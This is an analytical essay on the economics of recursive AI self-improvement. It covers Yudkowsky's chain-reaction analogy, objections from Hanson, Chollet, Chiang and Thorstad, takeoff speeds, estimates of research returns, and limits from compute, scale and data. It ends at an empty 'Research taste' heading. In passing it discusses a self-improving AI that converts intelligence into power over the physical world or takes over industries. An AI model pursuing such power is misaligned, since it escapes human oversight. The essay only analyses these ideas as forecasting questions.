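In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how large a return an AI would get from investing its thinking in improving its own thinking. He illustrates the possible answers with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Its growth depended on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission caused. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

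Yudkowsky describes three outcomes for AI. If k is less than 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so the improvement from work w might be only log w. An AI that put in 1,000 units of work would then gain about 6.9 units, and reinvesting those would add less than 0.01. If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually makes the world economy grow faster. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

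Fermi's reactor shows that the speed of growth depends on how soon returns arrive as well as on their size. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6 percent of them came out late. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth is exponential in both cases, but the delay alone makes it more than a thousand times slower. By this comparison, even an "explosion" could be steady exponential growth with a very short doubling time.

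Yudkowsky defends the argument for an intelligence explosion and lists its assumptions. An AI must be able to make major gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it. It must make them with computers it has or can quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories. It must be able to keep reinvesting the gains until it is far ahead of humans. Finally, it must be able to turn its intelligence into power over the physical world.

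His main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains by trial and error. If intelligence got steeply harder to improve, each step should have taken much longer than the one before. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argues that roughly constant effort therefore produced roughly constant or even rising gains. He then supposes that the mind being improved supplies the effort. Each gain would increase the effort behind the next one, and progress would accelerate.

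He therefore thinks that most self-improving systems would either get stuck early, like the AI systems of 2013, or break through and improve rapidly, and that few would spend long making slow, steady progress. He also argues that AI could go far beyond the human level, since people do mathematics and write programs with brains that evolved for different purposes.

The folding-in step is sound if the curve has the right shape, but evolution is weak evidence that it does. Yudkowsky admits that the fossil record is hard to quantify. Selection for intelligence probably got stronger over the period, which would hide diminishing returns, and some of the gain may have come from a single change, the ability to pass on knowledge. He also considers it almost certain that the difficulty of improving brains by natural selection follows a different curve from that of improving AI by engineering. The evidence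 does count against the fizzle, at least up to the human level, but it is much weaker above that level, where the argument for an explosion depends on it.

### Objections to the growth premises

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and eventually take over most industries. He thought an investor should want extraordinary evidence before believing the plan, and he compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team pursued that idea for years, and in 1968 it publicly demonstrated the computer mouse for the first time, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But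 its tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. That challenges the assumption that one system or team can go through the loop alone. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough. The key factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, and Engelbart's tools only helped people who still did all the thinking. An AI that does the research itself would do the thinking too, and it could run as many copies, which might find many of the small insights.

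The objection is stronger against a takeover by one project than against rapid growth. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson himself has forecast that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year. Ideas that spread widely can also produce an explosion without one project taking over.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that a mind works together with a body, an environment and a culture, so intelligence is not a quantity inside a machine that can be turned up. In his view, most human problem-solving ability lies in what civilization has accumulated, and a better brain alone would soon be limited by its surroundings. This challenges the proportionality thesis because it implies that a more intelligent machine would not be a proportionately better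 designer.

Chalmers had answered similar points about embodiment and culture five years earlier. He argued that if intelligence depends on a body and a society, engineers can build AI with both. He had also shown that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence, because any ability that helps to create more of itself is enough. These replies largely answer the philosophical part of Chollet's objection, but not the practical part, that a machine's surroundings may improve more slowly than the machine.

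Chollet also points to science, which has used its own results to improve its instruments and methods for centuries. He argues that the resources spent on research have grown exponentially while the rate of progress has stayed roughly steady. So a self-improving process can run for a very long time without exploding. One reply is that "steady" depends on the measure, as with chess ratings. Another is that science needed people, who take decades to raise and train, whereas self-improving AI could expand its own workforce. Neither reply shows that the extra workers would more than make up for the growing difficulty of research.

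The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared self-improving AI with a compiler in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay in the New Yorker. A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions a machine can run, and a good one makes the resulting program faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile itself. The new version runs faster, but it translates code in the same way, so compiling it again gains nothing. The example suggests that a program's ability to improve itself once doesn't show that it can keep doing so indefinitely.

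Chiang is right about compilers, and the same is true of any system that applies a fixed set of improvements to itself. The question is whether AI research works like that. An AI that only ran the same procedure faster would stop after one gain, but one that found new training methods would be changing the procedure. Liu and colleagues draw this distinction between the agent and its improver. The compiler example shows that self-application isn't enough for continued improvement, but not whether a system that can invent new methods would run out of them.

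Benthall tries to show that it would. He argues that improving intelligence partly means improving prediction, and that a predicting system has four things it might improve. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently change its prior, the assumptions it starts from before seeing any data. And it can't get better data by thinking alone, because that requires interacting with the world. Recalcitrance therefore becomes infinite at the limit for everything except data.

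This shows that a program can't improve forever by editing itself. But a limit matters in practice only if it is close, and Benthall doesn't estimate how close this one is. AI companies also don't keep the hardware and data fixed. Benthall calls his argument indecisive, and it is most useful as a reason to look for the constraint outside the machine.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, finds such a constraint in the time that experiments take. A more intelligent agent picks better hypotheses to test, but each test takes as long as before. In his simulations, intelligence is the probability that an agent picks the most productive hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. An agent at 0.9 can then be at most nine times as fast as one at 0.1, however hard the problem is. Even an agent that always chose correctly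 needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were fast.

The simulation's main result is built into its assumptions, because Luuk made the slow tests 100 times as long as the fast ones and did not let greater intelligence shorten them. In practice, clever researchers often find quicker experiments. Still, the objection is right that the premise about ever-shorter generations leaves out the time needed for testing. Luuk accepts that the objection is weaker for purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

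The philosopher David Thorstad gathers several of these doubts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He divides the hypothesis into three claims: the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement, this growth will accelerate, and the acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. He argues that the growth claims lack support. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and large increases in computing power often bring much smaller increases in performance. Anyone who predicts sustained acceleration despite this needs strong evidence, and he finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it.

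The best reply is to defend the weaker claim that an explosion could matter without continuing indefinitely. Chalmers restricts his thesis to a limited number of generations for this reason. A lack of evidence that acceleration would last also doesn't show that it would stop early. But the weaker claim still needs its own evidence, so Thorstad's criticism holds against anyone who treats an explosion as the default outcome, though it has much less force against someone who gives it a substantial probability.

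### Sudden and gradual takeoff

People who accept the argument still disagree about how abrupt the change would be. Luuk quotes a 2008 statement by Yudkowsky that, past the critical point, AI would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that the change would be more gradual. He reasoned that somebody will probably build and use a slightly worse AI before anyone builds one that is extremely good at research, so the world would already be changing fast when the more capable system arrived.

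Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. In a fast takeoff, people would see little warning in the economy before the most dramatic change.

His "slow" would be very fast by any historical standard. At the recent growth rate of around 3 percent a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year. A one-year doubling could follow immediately, so the economy could quadruple in five years, which would take about 47 years at the recent rate. Even the recent rate is historically unusual. Bostrom observes that people in earlier eras might have thought it preposterous for the world economy to double several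 times within one lifespan.

Bostrom and Christiano therefore mean very different things by "slow takeoff". Bostrom's lasts for decades or centuries, while Christiano's could transform the economy within a few years. Bostrom is also describing capability, whereas Christiano measures economic output, and a laboratory could build a vastly more capable system before that system visibly affected output. Christiano's test can help estimate how much warning society would get, but it can't show whether capability inside a company is already accelerating.

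The problem with the amplification premise also applies to a gradual takeoff. If each improvement makes the next one much harder, there may be neither a four-year doubling nor a one-year doubling. There is no longer much dispute that intelligent machines can design better ones, and whether people allow them to is partly a matter of choice. The argument depends mainly on the empirical question of how much AI improves when AI systems put more effort into improving it, and how quickly those returns shrink.

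## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones wanted to explain why American economic growth had stayed steady while the number of researchers soared. His equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. L is the amount of research labor, and δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is.

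The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them work on the same ideas or spend their time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves, which economists compare to fishing out a pond. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that team's yearly percentage gain halves each time the technology gets four times as good. If β is 1, the gain halves each time the technology gets twice as good.

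If β is above 0, a constant number of researchers can't keep growth exponential. Technology can still grow exponentially if the research workforce does, which is how Jones explained the American record. A then grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. If r is 2, each doubling of research effort doubles A twice. Effort here means all the work done so far, because technology builds on everything that came before. By this count, 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much effort as 100.

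### When AI does the research

Suppose AI takes over all of the research and runs on a fixed supply of computing power, C. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI workers, so L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Acceleration is self-sustaining if p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and incremental if r is below 1.

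Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down, because two copies need three months to write the next six papers and four copies then need four and a half months to write 18. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. If that pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

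Ideas get harder to find in both versions of the example, but the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. The tipping point, where both grow at the same rate, comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

The letter r can cause confusion because Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the returns parameter. The threshold is 1 for both, but if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns parameter is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

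Ord also points out that the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers grows but their intelligence does not. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence and would presumably choose the best mix of the two. Forethought tries to include such gains by counting any improvement as a doubling if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling efficiency would. This makes sense in principle, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much cleverer researcher is worth.

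### Ten doublings

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Under Jones's equation, each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

| r | β | Gain after one year | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 3.7-fold | 6.7 months | 15.3 months | 100 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
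| 1.2 | 0.5 | 4.2-fold | 5.6 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |

By the tenth doubling, progress is nearly five times as fast at r = 1.2 as at r = 0.8. If the equation still held, the faster curve would reach infinity after about 90 months. Yet the three curves are almost the same in the first year. The estimates of yearly efficiency gains that Cunningham and colleagues collected vary far too widely to distinguish 3.7 from 4.2. A company could be well into a self-sustaining acceleration, or well into a slowdown, before it could tell which from its own measurements.

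### Research that keeps getting harder

Because the early stages of the loop reveal so little, researchers have looked for evidence about r in the history of other technologies. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law, only because the industry kept adding researchers.

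In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) count "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They then divide a technology's growth rate by that number to get research productivity, which fell by 6.8 percent a year for chips and about 5 percent a year for crop yields. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

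Medicine shows a more uneven pattern. In 1985 each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 to just over one. But research productivity had risen substantially in the decade before 1985. Research on large language models, which is a young field, may also get easier before it gets harder.

The same data don't show that self-improvement must slow down. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the whole economy, between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn, and only 0.2 for chips. They assume that λ is 1, so r is one divided by β, or about 0.3 for the economy and 5 for chips. Chips, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, are therefore far above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

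Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly. The returns to that effort were excellent, since density grew by about 35 percent a year. If each improvement in chips had automatically increased the number of chip researchers to match, progress would have accelerated, at least until factories or something else slowed it. Thorstad's point that good ideas tend to get harder to find is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion. An explosion is ruled out only if β is greater than λ, but the evidence that research gets harder mostly shows that β is above 0.

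Economists also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that the earlier work infers a shortage of ideas from slow growth, which regulation or market structure could also cause. They tracked the patents of all American firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1 percent more on research obtained about 0.26 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained 0.48 percent more. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth didn't weaken, but other influences on growth did.

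If they are right, the β of 3.4 for the whole economy partly measures things unrelated to research. But patents cover only some ideas. The finding also matters less for AI than for economics, because recursive self-improvement depends on how much work it takes to improve a technology by a given percentage, however many separate ideas that involves. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

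### Estimates for software

Chips and corn are poor stand-ins for AI software because software doesn't have to be manufactured or grown. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies software directly. Its best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved continuously since 2013. The project regularly measures the program's playing strength, which the paper converts into algorithmic efficiency. The paper measures research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform, which checks proposed changes by running test games.

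The estimate of r for chess software is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This suggests that it falls short of the threshold of 1, but 1 is only a little more than one standard error away.

The usual shortcut, dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input, also proved unreliable on the chess data. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4. That is almost three times the more careful estimate and on the other side of the threshold. The shortcut works when effort and efficiency have both been growing exponentially for a long time, but it can be very inaccurate when they haven't.

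For each of four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for progress, the average time efficiency took to double. They combined it with a count of the people publishing in the field.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
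| Logic-puzzle solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The logic-puzzle solvers, known as SAT solvers, look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Linear programming finds the best way to divide up limited resources. All four central estimates are above 1, but only the SAT solvers' range stays above it. Their figure also has the weakest basis, because the two-year doubling time behind it was inferred rather than measured directly. It combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a study's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

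Forethought uses computer vision as the closest comparison to language modeling, then adjusts for what the vision estimate leaves out. That estimate covers only the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. It omits improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and entirely new abilities, which might raise it by another factor of two. With these included, Eth and Davidson's best guess is about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, which an AI confined to existing chips would lack.

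Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, cite a related estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration, leaving aside any human decision to slow down.

That seems a fair summary of such evidence, but much of it is judgment. The measured part is an estimate from computer vision, and its range already includes values above and below 1. The adjustments are as large as the measurement, and they move r in opposite directions. Someone who doubted the gains from new abilities, or who thought experiments mattered more, could use the same data to put r well below 1.

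### What counts as research effort

These estimates all compare progress with effort, so any mistake in counting effort carries over into r. The usual measure of effort is the number of papers or authors in a field, which misses much of the work behind language models. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections", which its inventors took from computer vision. A count of papers about language leaves out the work that produced those connections. Adding every paper on computer vision would be just as misleading, because most of that work never helped a language model.

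Counting the staff and computing power of AI companies avoids some of these problems, but it leaves out the universities whose ideas the companies borrow. This probably makes r look too low. Suppose efficiency and company research effort each doubled six times, which gives an r of 1. If university research grew more slowly, total effort might have doubled only four times, and r would be 1.5. But ideas from universities may often fail at the scale of the largest models, in which case counting only the companies is more accurate.

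Other errors make r look too high. If some of the progress came from growing computing power, counting only researchers wrongly credits all of it to them. The number of researchers may also depend on the rate of progress, because people move into fields that are going well. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate cause from effect in the chess data and didn't find one.

Even good records may not contain enough information. Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed 66 yearly observations of the American economy, but technology and the number of researchers had risen together so closely that, for separating λ from β, the data were worth only about three independent observations. The data couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. That is hard to believe, and it is likelier that effort was poorly measured. Either way,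 estimating r from these data requires assuming that the effort mattered.

Output is also hard to measure. For most kinds of AI software, researchers know only an average rate of improvement over several years, so they have to assume that progress was steady. A single average can't show whether progress was slowing down, which is what β is supposed to measure. Most studies also track how much computing power it takes to train a system, whereas the substitution L = C·A depends on how much it takes to run one, though the two often fall together.

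The most serious doubt is whether Jones's equation applies to an intelligence explosion at all. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work can happen at once, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Real experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A value of λ that fits a doubling of the workforce may therefore be much too high for a thousandfold increase.

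Better statistics won't remove that doubt, because the past contains no comparable case, but experiments could help. A company could randomly assign teams of researchers different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover, or test whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones. The results would also show how much of past progress came from better data, which existing records don't separate from better algorithms.

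### Returns just below the threshold

Progress could still be very fast if r, the returns parameter, were just below 1. When AI first takes over the research, the workforce may quickly grow enormously. Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025 and that full automation might shorten this to a month or two. That jump comes from the number of new workers, so it would happen whether r was 0.8 or 1.2, and r would determine what happens afterwards.

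In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before. The first five still take about 300 days in total and multiply efficiency by 32. The second year would bring roughly a fourfold gain, and the third about a 2.4-fold gain. Eth and Davidson compare the first year's gain to the recent pace of progress in the most capable systems, which also benefited from better chips and more spending. The AI in this example would make the same relative gain through software alone, starting from a level at which it could already do all AI research.

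The gain fades at a rate that depends on both λ and r. If r is 0.8 and λ is 1, the percentage growth rate halves each time efficiency rises 16-fold. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, it halves only after about a hundredfold rise. Heavier duplication (a lower λ) makes the first jump smaller but the later slowdown more gradual, because a shortfall in workforce growth then slows progress less.

Davidson and colleagues expect that even an r above 1 would eventually fall below 1, as software approaches the limit of what a given set of chips can do. An r of 1.2 with that limit close might produce a smaller total gain than an r of 0.8 with the limit far away. In the example of ten doublings, software improves a thousandfold in a little under four years if r is 1.2, and in a little over eight if r is 0.8. For a government trying to prepare, that difference in timing may matter less than whether a thousandfold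 improvement is possible on existing chips at all.

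## Whether chips, data or human judgement would hold the loop back

Better software could supply more AI workers, but they would also need chips to run experiments, because researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training a model with it. Suppose a company has a hundred promising ideas and enough chips to test ten a month. Ten times as many researchers would mostly add to the backlog. They would speed up progress only if they could work out in advance which ideas would fail, or design tests that needed less computing power.

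Two inputs are complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, and the company responds by using 2 percent more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

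With K for the computing power spent on experiments and L for research labor, a common formula is

speed of progress = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Giving both inputs equal weight, one half each, is an assumption. The table shows the speed of progress, as a multiple of today's, if labor grew while K stayed fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
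| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is below 1, adding AI researchers without adding compute can't push progress past a fixed speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. The same figure in AI research would limit progress to five or six times today's speed. Progress would then slow, because ideas also get harder to find.

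### Four companies, two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, so they could look at how far the companies shifted toward it.

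When Whitfill and Wu measured experiments by raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. But the companies' best models also grew enormously, and researchers may learn little about a huge model by testing a tiny one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning how many training runs the size of its latest models a company's research chips could support. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

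Both answers come from the same spending pattern, in which a growing share of the money went to computing power. The price of a unit of computing power was falling, so the growing share means companies were substituting toward it. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, and a company that spends a larger share on something as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it.

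If σ is above 1, software can sustain its own acceleration on fixed chips whenever the returns parameter r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, acceleration requires research to get easier as the technology improves. But if research did get easier in this way, a human team of constant size would also produce an acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

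Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The version with raw computing power has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the estimate. The other version relies on a very rough assumption. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs they want to compare, barely changes in their data. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs, unless the two sources define training differently.

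The result for raw computing power is also uncertain. It stayed above 1 in most checks, but a different way of calculating chip prices gave 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Cheaper experiments and smaller test models

Forethought argues that a shortage of chips would matter only late in an intelligence explosion. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. AI researchers could also test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments early and design more informative ones. The estimates from manufacturing may be a poor guide, because they come from places where the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than the effect of making workers smarter.

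Forethought adds that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments at the end of the decade than at the start. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

It concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, a range in which chips would make little difference early on. That seems optimistic, because by the formula above, a thousandfold increase in labor makes progress about 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only about ten times as fast if σ is 0.83. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. The estimate relies partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and Forethought calls it very tentative.

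### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small test models are useful only if the methods that help them also help large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important methods help large models far more. They started from an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they trained small models with and without the period's main innovations. The innovations they tested made the small models only about eight times as efficient. Including published estimates for the ones they couldn't test raised the total to about 76 times.

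Two changes accounted for most of the difference, because their benefit grows with computing power. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, to the transformer. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the computing power of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, of which the two changes contribute 88 percent on a logarithmic scale.

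Much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore depend on growing computing power. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company trained larger models every year without changing its method, its algorithms could appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, and not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. This weakens Forethought's point about the past decade, because the progress that continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer may have come partly from larger training runs. It also means that researchers who can run only small tests might overlook an advance like the transformer.

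The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is tiny by current standards. The 3,360-fold figure depends on the trends continuing far beyond that size, and the study leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning since 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues show how such scale dependence could stop the loop. In their extreme example, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 makes the system a hundred times as capable, but raising it further has no effect.

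They also suggest a way around this limit. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because growing computing power gave them little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might search for methods that get more from small runs, as university laboratories already do. No one has shown how far that search could go. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that scale dependence could plausibly block an explosion based on software alone. If algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, from a central estimate of 1.2 to 0.6.

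### Growth spurts

Even with plenty of chips, AI might speed up some parts of the research and not others. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps, whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two steps, and A is the efficiency of the whole process. If A1 and A2 both start at 1, the process uses 2 units of resources. If AI makes the second step a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 1.01 units, so the whole process becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Even if the second step used no resources, the whole process would be only twice as efficient as at the start.

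The early gains would look much more promising. The first doubling of the second step's efficiency improves the whole by 33 percent, the next by 20 percent and the one after that by 11 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think spurts are very likely. A spurt can also end when one part reaches its own limit. If a piece of code already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, improving the code can at most double its speed.

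They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster. New model designs are harder to check. A company could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, then stall until AI could also improve the slower part of the work.

### Acceleration in code and mathematics alone

Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities are strongest in work a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. The loop can continue if only the narrow capabilities improve. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI got better only slowly at managing a hospital or running a building site, and economic growth might hardly change.

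Progress would be very uneven. Long-standing problems in mathematics might be solved quickly while messier fields advanced slowly. Anyone who looked only at coding benchmarks would think an explosion was under way, even though national output looked normal.

The gap might not last, because a narrow system could discover something with broad uses. Forethought thinks the most likely such discovery is a method that learns from far fewer examples. The same learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a network that has learned chess is bad at Go. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. If AI learned as efficiently as people do, a thousand volunteers in each job could give it more than 300 years of experience in that job by recording their work for four months.

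That is a good argument that an efficient learning method would spread to other kinds of work, but it doesn't show that narrow AI would find one. Forethought also acknowledges that companies may refuse to share records of how they work, since those records often give them an advantage.

### Data

Data might limit the loop. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributes a 12-fold gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2025 to better text collections, and a 3.7-fold gain to better model designs and training methods. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of publicly known methods and public data from each year, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data and a few scale-dependent changes may explain most software progress.

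This matters because much of the improvement in data came from filtering the same web pages more carefully, which can bring only limited gains. But careful selection matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text, so it may matter less for large models than the experiment suggests. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do a lot of this work themselves, by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. In that case the loop itself would produce better data, so the need for it would not hold the loop back.

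The quality of data would probably hold back a software-based loop more than the quantity. Researchers can use the same data in every experiment, and more efficient software learns more from it. For quality, companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, but once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any person could.

Another difficulty, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax", is that AI may understand the methods it invents less well than existing ones. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. If AI invents a replacement, it will have no such material to learn from.

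Forethought replies that these obstacles would slow the loop without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive generations would have taken 12, eight and five months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and seven and a half months, so each is still faster than the last. This holds if the slowdown stays the same, but if good data became harder to make with every generation, later generations could take longer than earlier ones. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion, but it doesn't measure how the slowdown would change.

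### Research taste

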